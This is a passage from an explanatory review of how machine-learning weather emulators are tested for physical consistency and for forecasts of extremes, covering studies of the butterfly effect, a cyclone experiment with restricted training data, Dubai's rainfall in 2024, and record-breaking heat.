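A more demanding test is to give the emulator correct values for some variables and measure whether the others improve. In 1969 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues ran this test on an early physical model. They fed it correct temperatures during a run, and its winds moved towards the correct ones because temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another.

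Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, repeated the exercise with four emulators. Each ran freely for 30 days, long enough for its forecast to stop tracking the real weather. For the next 30 days, the researchers replaced one variable with its reanalysis value every six hours and compared the remaining variables with those in an uncorrected run. The main reported effect on those variables was 52.2 percent for Prithvi WxC, 46.2 for Aurora, 42.6 for FourCastNet and 20.5 for GraphCast.

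GraphCast's low figure is harder to interpret because it received correct temperatures at only 26 of its 37 levels, while the other emulators received them at every level. When Diggikar and colleagues inserted temperature at all 37, errors at the top of the atmosphere amplified themselves and badly degraded GraphCast's pressure and wind fields. Leaving out the 11 highest levels prevented this. The mathematical results that support the method also assume gradual correction, and abrupt replacement may itself cause instability.

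The test lacks a reliable expected response in the tropics, because physical models give different results there. Charney's group recovered tropical winds too, provided the inserted temperatures were very accurate. A 2000 study with a more detailed NASA model found that the temperatures would have to be unrealistically accurate. Aurora and Prithvi WxC improved their tropical winds, which Diggikar and colleagues take as confirming Charney's view. It could equally mean that both emulators link temperature and wind too tightly near the equator.

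GraphCast also blew up in the two-year rollouts by Lehmann and colleagues, so its instability in the insertion test may have been a warning. But those rollouts were separate from the insertion test, and one model doing badly on both is not enough to establish a link.

### The growth of tiny errors

Pangu-Weather did much worse on a test with very small disturbances. In a detailed physical model, a tiny change to the initial state grows extremely fast wherever there are storm clouds. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in the changed run are unrelated to those in the original. The differences then spread to larger scales, and after about two weeks they affect the largest weather patterns. This "butterfly effect" sets a limit on forecasting that better observations can't remove, because smaller initial errors grow faster.

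Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather showed none of this rapid growth. Taken at face value, this result would wrongly imply that forecasts could extend indefinitely, given good enough observations. With initial errors of the size that forecasters face, the model behaved broadly like a physical one.

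Their follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), covered six learned or hybrid models and the German physical model ICON. Each ran five forecasts from 26 June 2021, with initial differences a thousandth the size of today's uncertainty. The measure of divergence was

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

the variance among the five forecasts in the eastward and northward wind, about 9 km up. In ICON with a 2.5 km grid it grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such burst.

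GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM did show faster early error growth, and GraphCast even implied a forecasting limit of about 15 days, close to ICON's 12 to 13. But in ICON the differences between forecasts appeared where it was raining and came mostly from air spreading out or converging, whereas in the emulators they had no such connection with rain. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM from graphics processors to ordinary ones, the rapid growth disappeared. The models use less precise arithmetic on graphics processors, and its rounding errors can exceed the tiny differences being tested. A check for a forecasting limit alone would therefore have passed GraphCast because of numerical noise.

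Smoothing does not explain the emulators' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect. ICON on an 80 km grid is about as smooth as most of them, yet it still showed the effect. NeuralGCM and GenCast did not, even though NeuralGCM has a conventional solver and GenCast produces sharper forecasts.

Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, disputes the conclusion because small changes can alter Pangu-Weather's track for Typhoon Khanun of 2023. The two findings are compatible. Pangu-Weather is chaotic in the ordinary sense that different starting states lead to different forecasts, but the differences between its forecasts don't grow faster as the initial difference shrinks.

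### Why these models still forecast well

The initial errors in operational forecasts are large enough to grow directly in the big weather systems, doubling about once a day, and the emulators reproduce this growth. The faster cloud-scale growth would dominate only if forecasters cut their initial errors to about a tenth of their present size. Selz and Craig see no indication so far that the missing butterfly effect harms operational forecasts, but they think it might matter in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone turning into a mid-latitude storm.

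Failing to reproduce the butterfly effect may even improve forecasts. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained identical networks on the Lorenz 96 system, a toy model of the atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals showed something close to the effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average influence of the small scales without reproducing their rapid error growth.

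They found a similar trade-off in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The 24-hour network has no butterfly effect and gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network, run on its own, has rapid error growth that resembles the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the toy system, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, which gives errors more chances to build up, and because it generates more variation at the smallest scales than physics allows.

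Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. This should be practically impossible with physical equations, because friction and mixing destroy information, and reversing them makes small errors grow very rapidly. The backward network still had skill to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart. Evidently, a network can predict large-scale weather well without reproducing the processes that make the atmosphere irreversible.

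The two groups explain the missing butterfly effect differently. Selz and Craig emphasise that reanalyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in their test, so a network trained on them cannot learn how such small differences grow. The Lorenz 96 data contain no such errors, and the effect still vanished when the small scales were missing. Missing scales can therefore be enough to remove the effect, though both causes may operate in real emulators.

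Every emulator in the comparison fails the butterfly test, so the test can't show which ones will break down in a warmer climate. Among the Pangu-Weather networks, the one that comes closest to passing also produces the worst forecasts.

### The right amount of detail in the wrong arrangement

GenCast generates each ensemble member by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025), which introduced GenCast, reports sharp forecasts whose energy at each scale closely matches ERA5 after 1 and 15 days. The *MAUSAM* evaluation also found an almost exact match in wind.

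*Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes a later study, led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, of jet-stream winds in a year of forecasts from 2021. GenCast did well at the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, but at scales below about 400 km the wind energy in its forecasts rose with lead time, whereas in ECMWF's physical models it fell. Maps of how sharply the wind energy changed from place to place showed speckles like television static where the edges of the jet stream should have been. The team found the same flat energy spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS. Kim suspects that some of the noise used to generate the forecasts remains in them.

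A spectrum can fail to show this because it measures how much variation there is at each scale, but not where it occurs. For example, in one row of eight points, the wind could be 8 metres per second at a single point and zero elsewhere. In another, it could be about 2.8 metres per second at every point, blowing left or right at random. Both rows have the same total energy and, on average, the same energy at every wavelength, but only the first contains a strong gust.

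Kim and Yoon's team used a second measure, which a model is less likely to pass by chance. They split the wind into a rotating part and a part that spreads out or converges. At scales below about 400 km, the two parts had equal energy in GenCast, as they would in random noise, but different energy in the physical models.

GenCast still beats conventional ensembles on many standard scores, so this is another fault that barely affects ordinary accuracy measures. The 2021 forecasts do not show whether it matters for anything else, because they involve no change in climate and the comparison does not link the noise to bad forecasts of cyclones or other extremes.

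### Learned relationships in the stratosphere

Hakim and Masanam chose experiments with known outcomes. Lassen and colleagues wanted a method for finding relationships worth testing, so they had experts select the quantities and used ERA5 to identify which ones predict future conditions. They applied the method to the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the pressure pattern over the Arctic and its surroundings. In the lower stratosphere, unusual values of the index can persist and influence the weather below for several weeks.

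They took 772 winter dates when the index was close to neutral and searched for earlier conditions, such as wind strength and the amount of wave energy travelling upward, that predicted how it would change over the next ten days. They kept a relationship only if it pointed the same way in at least 95 percent of repeated trials on winters held out from the search and passed a test against shuffled data. They kept 283 of 7,875 single conditions and 672 of more than four million pairs.

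Lassen and colleagues then started Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu, an emulator from Chinese researchers, on the same dates. For each of the 672 cases, they compared the average forecast of the index with the average in ERA5. The results for days six to ten were:

| | Error in average index | Temperature error (°C) | Eastward wind error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 0.09 | 2.17 | 5.49 |
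| FengWu | 0.15 | 1.76 | 4.49 |
| GraphCast | 0.17 | 2.29 | 5.73 |

FengWu had the lowest temperature and wind errors throughout. It also reproduced the relationships best for the first three days, but by day ten it was the worst of the three. For strong falls in the index, its error was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for GraphCast and 0.15 for Pangu-Weather.

This result is harder to attribute to smoothing than many of the others. Forecasts that always gave the correct mean of the possible futures would produce blurred maps, but their average over a group of dates would still match the average outcome. FengWu's error in the average index therefore suggests a real fault in how its stratosphere evolves. However, some of the conditions summarise up to 30 days of earlier weather, which the emulators never receive, and Lassen and colleagues acknowledge that this missing information could explain part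 of the disagreement.

The 672 cases are also far from independent, since they all draw on the same 772 dates. The dates run from the winter of 1979/80 to that of 2024/25, and Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were trained on 1979–2017, so most of the test falls within their training period. Lassen and colleagues do not claim that the relationships hold in other periods, and they did not test the emulators in a new climate. Their ranking puts Pangu-Weather ahead of GraphCast, as the two-year rollouts did, but a random ranking of two models would have an even chance of matching that order.

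### How similar the emulators are inside

Different emulators may have learned much the same description of the atmosphere. In *The physics of AI weather models*, a set of slides, Craig, Selz and colleagues report that five-day forecasts from different emulators tend to be good or bad on the same occasions, more so than forecasts from an emulator and a conventional model. They also compared the internal states of GraphCast and Aurora, which have different designs, by measuring whether the two networks represent the same pairs of places as similar. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the score was about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics. Comparable scores for models of molecules usually lie between 0.03 and 0.55.

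*The physics of AI weather models* (2026), a paper on the same work, suggests that the emulators may be solving different physical equations from those in conventional models. It treats each grid location as a particle moving through the network's internal space towards a state of minimum "free energy", a quantity the network learns. In support, it finds that GraphCast and Aurora adjust large scales in their early layers and smaller scales in later ones. The idea is still a hypothesis, and nobody knows what this free energy corresponds to in the atmosphere.

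The comparison of internal states is preliminary and uses single locations in January 2020. If the agreement holds more widely, two emulators with different designs could still fail in the same conditions for the same reason. The agreement would be reassuring in a new climate if it comes from the real structure of the atmosphere, but not if it comes from the ECMWF data both networks learned from.

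## A forecast model trained without strong cyclones

Published emulators differ in design, training data and training method, so it is hard to tell why one fails where another succeeds. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by training the same network on five versions of ERA5, one of which contained no strong tropical cyclones. They then tested the networks on the strongest cyclones of 2018 to 2023. The "gray swans" of the title are physically possible events stronger than any in the training record.

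The network was the original FourCastNet, an emulator from NVIDIA that dates from 2022 and predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps.

### Five versions of the training record

Meteorologists grade hurricanes and typhoons, both tropical cyclones, from Category 1 to 5 by wind speed. Sun and colleagues instead used central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. For each six-hourly state from 1979 to 2015, they took the lowest sea-level pressure between 30°S and 30°N. This minimum was below about 989 hPa in 25% of the states and below about 970 hPa in 5%.

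They chose 988 hPa as the cut-off for a strong cyclone. The median Category 3 storm has a pressure of 987 hPa in ERA5, so removing every state below the cut-off excludes roughly Categories 3 to 5. They also removed the two states before each of these, because part of FourCastNet's training uses the next two states as targets. Lowering the cut-off from 989 to 988 hPa kept the total removed at 25 percent.

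The experiment tested the model on "Category 5" storms, defined as those that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Five to seven real storms reach Category 5 every year, but only 20 qualified in six years because ERA5 underestimates the depth of tropical cyclones. One of the 20 never happened, and Sun and colleagues trace it to an error in the physical model behind ERA5.

| Version | What the researchers removed |
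|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| Restricted | All states with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, and the two before each: a quarter of the record |
| Random | A quarter of the record, picked at random from states without a strong cyclone |
| No Western Pacific | States with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | States with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

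The random version is a control. A network trained on a quarter less data might do worse for that reason alone, so the random version matches the restricted one in size and mix of seasons but keeps every strong cyclone.

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version, each starting from different random weights, for a total of 25. Each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors, so all 25 took about 700 processor-days. They chose FourCastNet over a newer emulator mainly because of the computing time required.

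### Forecasts of the strongest storms

Hurricane Lee, one of the 20 test storms, strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in September 2023. For each version of the training data, five networks forecast Lee from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts. With the full and random versions, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all the forecasts, though about a day late. With the restricted version, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days.

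On Lee, all five restricted networks did worse than all five full ones. If the training data made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts started a day before a storm's pressure fell through 988 hPa, the restricted networks predicted the storm's deepening with some skill for about a day. The predicted deepening then slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts started a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the restricted networks weakened it towards the intensities in their training data. The full and random networks forecast the storms fairly well, though they also made them somewhat too weak.

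Part of the restricted networks' failure may come from how Sun and colleagues removed the storms. They also deleted the two states before each strong one, so no storm in the remaining data deepens past 988 hPa. The training data contain many cyclones at 990 hPa, all of which stop deepening. The networks may have learned that pattern correctly, in which case the failure isn't purely one of extrapolation. A real historical record doesn't omit thousands of states in which storms were about to intensify, although it too has a strongest storm. The random control doesn't test this explanation because it keeps all the strong storms.

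The experiment also tested a large jump in intensity. FourCastNet could not extrapolate from Category 2 cyclones to Category 5, but this does not show whether an emulator trained on the full record could forecast a storm slightly deeper than any in it.

### Accuracy scores that did not change

Sun and colleagues scored the full, random and restricted versions on forecasts started on the 1st and 15th of every month in 2018. They used RMSE and the anomaly correlation, which measures how well the predicted departures from normal match the actual ones. The versions scored similarly on both measures, globally and in the tropics alone, for the height of the 500 hPa surface and for the wind about 1.5 km up.

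Errors in strong cyclones barely affect the RMSE for the tropics because the storms are small and rare. A storm core with a radius of 200 km covers about 0.05 percent of the area between 30°S and 30°N. If a forecast of surface pressure were wrong by 20 hPa throughout that core and perfect everywhere else, the RMSE for the tropics would be only about 0.4 hPa. Most days have no Category 5 storm, so averaging over a year shrinks the effect further.

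More targeted accuracy tests did not reveal the problem either. The restricted networks predicted the positions of Category 5 storms about as well as the other networks did, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. They also forecast Category 1 and 2 storms about as well, which is more worrying because a developer who suspected a problem with strong cyclones would probably check weaker ones first.

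### Strong storms in other places

The restricted record still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because the removal applied only to the tropics and low-pressure systems in the middle latitudes often get that deep. These mid-latitude systems did not help the restricted networks, and Sun and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour, and its winds are strongest near the centre. A mid-latitude cyclone draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. Very low pressure nearly always comes with strong wind in the tropics, but often comes with light wind in the middle latitudes.

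Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted intensification for all 13 test storms there, and those trained without strong North Atlantic storms did so for all four in the Atlantic. Many of these forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. The networks were still worse than the full version overall, but those trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched it on three of the 13.

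This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs contain enough information to identify the location, and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. They suggest that the remaining shortfall comes from having fewer strong storms in the training data. The Western Pacific accounts for about half of the storms removed from the restricted record, so the networks trained without it lost many examples.

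These results make training-data coverage, meaning whether the training data contain events comparable to the one in question, a serious alternative to both accuracy and physical checks as a predictor of failure. Coverage is harder to measure than it sounds. Someone who checked only the range of pressures in the restricted record would have concluded that the test storms were well inside it. It takes some knowledge of meteorology to recognize that typhoons are comparable to hurricanes and mid-latitude storms are not.

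### Gradient-wind balance

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the forecast storms obeyed a physical balance. Geostrophic balance fails near the centre of a cyclone, because air moving in a tight circle also has a centrifugal acceleration outward. Above the layer where friction with the surface matters, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy gradient-wind balance instead:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

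Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the wind around the centre, g the gravitational acceleration and f the Coriolis parameter. The left side is the inward acceleration due to pressure, and the right side is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis accelerations.

Take a point 100 km from the centre, at about 20 degrees latitude, where f is 0.00005 per second. Suppose the pressure surface rises by 2.8 metres for each kilometre outward, which gives an inward acceleration of 0.0275 m/s². A wind of 50 m/s balances it:

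50²/100,000 + 0.00005 × 50 = 0.025 + 0.0025 = 0.0275

Geostrophic balance leaves out the first term and would require a wind of 550 m/s.

If a forecast had the same pressure field but a wind of only 35 m/s, the right side would be 0.014, about half of what is needed, and the check would flag the storm. But if the forecast pressure slope were also about half as steep, a 35 m/s wind would balance it, and the storm would pass the check with winds 15 m/s too weak. A model can therefore underestimate the strength of every cyclone and still satisfy gradient-wind balance.

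Sun and colleagues applied the check at 500 hPa, around 5.5 km up, averaging the wind around each storm. The 20 cyclones in ERA5 satisfied the balance at all distances. Forecasts from the full and restricted versions both violated it within about 200 km of the centre. The winds implied by the pressure field had about the right strength, but their maximum was too far out. The violation was largest in forecasts that started from storms already below 988 hPa. In forecasts that started earlier, the full version was slightly closer to balance, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

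The version that forecast the storms fairly well was thus no better balanced than the version that failed. A forecaster could not have chosen between them using the balance check, RMSE, storm tracks or performance on weak storms, and would have had to know what data each was trained on.

This is good evidence against gradient-wind balance as a predictor of this failure. The check still has some value, since it revealed a real fault in the full version that the accuracy scores did not show. Both versions also made strong storms too weak, and the imbalance might be related to that shared error. But Sun and colleagues measured balance in the Category 5 forecasts themselves, so even a large difference between the versions could only have helped diagnose the failure after it occurred.

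They also tested only one balance at one level, and other work suggests that this balance is hard to measure. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) applied a gradient-wind check to forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in November 2023. The pressure fields of several emulators contained so much unphysical noise that they had to be smoothed first. After smoothing, the IFS was closer to ERA5 than the emulators were, but the results were not enough to conclude that the emulators' wind and pressure were worse balanced than those of physics-based models.

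*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) notes that the balance holds exactly only in a steady storm that is barely moving. It therefore examines whether the departures from balance in an emulator called Bris are physically reasonable, and compares them with those in a conventional model. This kind of check might find differences between FourCastNet's versions that the simpler check missed.

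### Whether enforcing the balance would help

In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues noted that every version of the model violated the balance, and inferred that forcing a network to obey such constraints might not help it forecast gray swans. They left this inference out of the abstract published in May 2025.

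The body of the published paper says that adding the balance to the training objective could help the network learn the relationship, perhaps at some loss of accuracy or of other physical properties. It still warns that forecasts of gray swans may not improve, and it gives the lack of comparable storms in the training data as the main reason for the failure. The published version is also more cautious elsewhere, saying that emulators "might" fail to forecast globally unprecedented extremes accurately, where the preprint said they "will".

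The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. None of the versions analysed satisfied the balance and nobody enforced it, so the experiment can't show what enforcement would do. It does show that a network can violate the balance and still forecast the central pressure of very strong storms fairly well. In a later essay for *SIAM News*, Sun and colleagues leave open whether more physical constraints would improve extrapolation.

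If missing examples are the main cause, the natural remedy is to supply them. Sun and colleagues suggest using a physics-based model to generate storms stronger than any on record and adding these to the training data. A fast emulator could pick out the simulations most likely to produce such storms. The physics would then come from the training data rather than from a constraint on the network.

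### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

FourCastNet was already an old design when the paper came out. Sun and colleagues expect other emulators to share its limits because they learn in the same way, but they call this speculation. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested the same type of network on an extreme Californian storm with future warming added, and the network lost almost all of the warming's effect within 24 hours. That extends the result to another kind of weather but not to other designs. *Beyond the record* (2026) uses newer ensemble models to dispute the claim that emulators in general share these limits.

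The Chicago group has also studied newer emulators and a different kind of extreme, the heavy rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, give a 24-hour total of 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, and 259.5 mm at the wettest station in the country. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a box 100 km across peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a previous high of 33 mm for that box between 1979 and 2021.

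Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, compared forecasts from three emulators:

| | Days ahead | Peak 12-hour rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | – | 60 |
| GraphCast | 5 | over 50 |
| AIFS | 5 | over 50 |
| GraphCast | 8 | over 40 |
| FuXi | 5 | about 25 |
| FuXi | 1 | 44 |

GraphCast and AIFS forecast far more rain for Dubai than had ever fallen there in their training data. They might have extrapolated from weaker storms nearby, or learned from equally heavy rain in other places, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The training data contained many storms with rain that heavy. The Dubai rain came from a mid-latitude type of cyclone, and cyclones of this type had produced up to 126 mm in 12 hours between 20°N and 50°N. Even near Dubai, neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented by itself,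 but together they carried more moisture northward than at any time in the record.

To decide between the explanations, the researchers capped rainfall in the training data at 30 mm per 12 hours for all similar storms outside the Dubai area, left the local data unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the result. Its forecast for Dubai then dropped to just over 30 mm. The change should have made no difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms.

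This is convincing evidence that GraphCast's forecast depended on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate. Capping the rain left the storms in the training data, which gave the network many examples in which a very moist inflow produced only 30 mm. The altered model may have learned this false relationship and applied it to Dubai. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that retraining from scratch without the storms, as they had done with FourCastNet, would be a cleaner test, but it would have required too much computing.

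Accuracy scores again did not reveal the change, because the altered GraphCast had almost the same global RMSE and anomaly correlation as the original across 72 forecasts spread over 2024. It still predicted the right circulation over Arabia, so checking wind against pressure would probably have missed the fault too. A local water budget seems more promising because it would compare rain with the moisture flowing into the region, and the altered model had reduced the rain but not the inflow.

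### Where coverage falls short

Training on comparable storms didn't guarantee a good forecast. Sun and colleagues also looked at the five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included wetter ones, yet its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

Smoothing is probably part of the reason. FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai was well above the local record and its five-day forecast was below it, although both relied on training with the same rainfall history. FuXi's predicted rainfall loses fine detail quickly as the forecast goes on, so a spectral check on rainfall would have given a useful warning. A check on wind might not have, since Kasteleyn and colleagues found slightly less smoothing in FuXi's five-day winds than in GraphCast's.

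Gaps in training data can also cause subtler errors than a missed storm. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) finds that weather and climate emulators produce present-day temperatures that are too low, as one would expect if they stay close to the climate of their training data, which is centred 25 to 30 years earlier. This bias can arise even when no single day is unprecedented.

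A gap in the training data does not always lead to failure. StormGen, a generative model of rainfall in individual storms, was trained without the 96 most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that the storms it generated still extended well into the excluded range. Its task was easier in some ways than FourCastNet's. It was given the opening rainfall of each withheld storm and a signal that the storm belonged to an extreme type, and it had to produce a range of plausible storms rather than forecast a particular one. FourCastNet had no such signal, and its restricted version weakened storms even when they were already at record strength for its training data.

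## The dispute over record-breaking heat and tropical cyclones

Sun and colleagues created a gap in FourCastNet's training data by removing strong cyclones. The historical record also has gaps, and record-breaking weather reveals some of them every year.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the physics-based HRES on records set in 2018 and 2020 over all land except Antarctica. A record is any value beyond the highest temperature, lowest temperature or strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

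Over all land points and dates in 2020, all three emulators beat HRES on surface wind at nearly every lead time, and GraphCast and FuXi beat it on temperature at most lead times. But on the records, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the shortest forecasts. The pattern was the same in 2018. On this evidence, someone who chose a model by its average error would have chosen a less accurate one for forecasting records.

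Most of these records are less unusual than the term suggests. A temperature that breaks the January record in one grid cell may be ordinary there in March, or in January a few hundred kilometres south. Neighbouring cells also count separately, so one heatwave can produce thousands of records. Some records also had precedents in GraphCast's training data, because the version used for the 2020 forecasts was trained on ERA5 up to 2019.

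### How the errors grew

The further an event went beyond the old record, the more the emulators underestimated it. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin. HRES had about the same error for cold records of any size and only a mild tendency to underestimate large heat and wind records. The emulators also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number.

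Zhang and colleagues think the emulators behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data for each place. They suggest that HRES avoids this because it solves physical equations, which also hold for unfamiliar values. The hypothesis is reasonable, but tests that measure only forecast errors, as theirs do, can't show that the physics made the difference.

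Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, that comparing HRES with an emulator trained on squared error confuses the type of forecast with its quality. The emulator forecasts the average of the possible futures, while HRES computes one of them, and averages are less extreme than individual outcomes.

A small calculation shows how much this explains. Suppose that a day's temperature differs from normal by the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. A forecaster can know the first part, which has a variance of 12°C², but nobody can know the second, which has a variance of 4°C². A perfect average forecast equals the first part. A perfect single run adds a random part of its own, with the right variance but no connection to what will happen. On days that turn out 12°C above normal, they perform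 as follows:

| | Perfect average | Perfect single run |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (°C) | −3 | −3 |
| RMSE (°C) | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| How often it forecasts 12°C or more | a fifth as often as this happens | as often as this happens |

On days 16°C above normal, both forecasts are 4°C too low on average. The error grows linearly even though neither forecast has a cap, and the average forecast also predicts too few extremes. A perfect average forecast would therefore produce two of the main findings about the emulators.

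But the single run has no advantage in the first two rows, because its random part is equally likely to err in either direction. HRES had less bias and lower RMSE on the real records, which the difference in type can't explain. Wessel and colleagues' figures also suggest another cause. In 2022, HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80 percent of heat records, whereas a random member of a good ensemble would be above it about half the time. HRES then ran on a 9 km grid and the ensemble on one of about 18 km. The reference was the analysis from which HRES starts. HRES probably shares local detail with that reference, especially near mountains and coasts.

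Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast and HRES on only the cases in which both forecast a record. This test should have favored GraphCast, because a perfect average forecast has a lower squared error than another forecast based on the same information, on any set of cases selected by the forecasts alone. HRES still did better.

Lack of precedent doesn't explain this well either. The GraphCast version in that test was trained further on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, so its training data contained the records it was forecasting. HRES's large advantage in short forecasts also counts against averaging as the main cause, because possible outcomes have barely diverged that early in a forecast. A lack of local detail at the surface would fit both facts, though neither study isolates its effect.

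### Ensemble forecasts of heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues used ensembles to compare forecasts of the same type. They took temperature forecasts over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two Google DeepMind emulators, WeatherNext 2 (which uses the FGN model) and an operational version of GenCast. They also made a version of ECMWF's ensemble with statistical corrections based on its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

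A record was again a value above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5, this time for the same cell, month and hour. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not.

| | Records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
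| ECMWF ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Corrected ECMWF ensemble | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The ranges in the first column cover the different lead times, and the other columns are for three days ahead.

In forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the ECMWF ensemble underpredicted the midday temperature in London on 19 July 2022, whereas the emulators, particularly GenCast, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

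The row for the corrected ensemble is the most informative. A simple statistical adjustment removed most of the physical ensemble's misses, so those misses came largely from a bias and too little spread, which have little to do with whether a model can extrapolate. Counting misses isn't enough, however, because the corrected ensemble achieved its low count partly by forecasting far too many records.

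Ordinary accuracy was a good guide to performance on records here. Averaged over all days, CRPS at three days ahead was 25 percent better than ECMWF's for WeatherNext 2, 17 percent better for GenCast and 14 percent better for the corrected ensemble, and the three ranked in the same order on records. The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that the problem lies partly in using RMSE to score single forecasts, rather than in accuracy scores in general.

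The result depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. The table uses ECMWF's operational analysis, which contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble has a better Brier score than either emulator for records three days ahead, though it still misses more records.

The emulators' advantage is smaller but still clear at weather stations, which provide a more independent test. At 5,778 stations, 50 to 52 percent of records exceeded every member of the emulators' ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ECMWF's.

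Zhang and colleagues had expected ensemble emulators to have similar trouble with records. For heat in 2022, the emulators had no more trouble than the leading physics-based ensemble. This result covers one year and one variable, and near-surface temperature varies more smoothly than wind or rain. Wessel and colleagues don't rule out limits to extrapolation, and say it remains an open question whether emulators can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

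### Cyclones in the right place with weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, tests ensemble emulators on 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least Category 1. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, the researchers ran GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they used archived forecasts from FGN and operational GenCast, both of which had also been trained on ECMWF's operational analyses. They compared all the emulators with ECMWF's physical ensemble.

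Chalumeau and colleagues scored the tracks by turning each ensemble's predicted positions into a map of probability density and reading off the value at the storm's actual position. In 2025, FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90 percent of the 41 storms with enough usable tracks, and GenCast did better on 78 percent. In the earlier years, GenCast did better than ECMWF's ensemble on 68 percent of storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58 percent.

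The track score uses only the ensemble members in which the storm appears, and the test includes only storms that happened, so it can't detect an emulator that invents cyclones. Other evidence on tracks is mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues note that a physics-based American ensemble outperformed the emulator ensembles in an earlier benchmark, *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026), which used different models, seasons and scores. In real-time forecasting, however, Google DeepMind's hurricane model outperformed all other public guidance in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific in 2026, according to figures in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). It also beat the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

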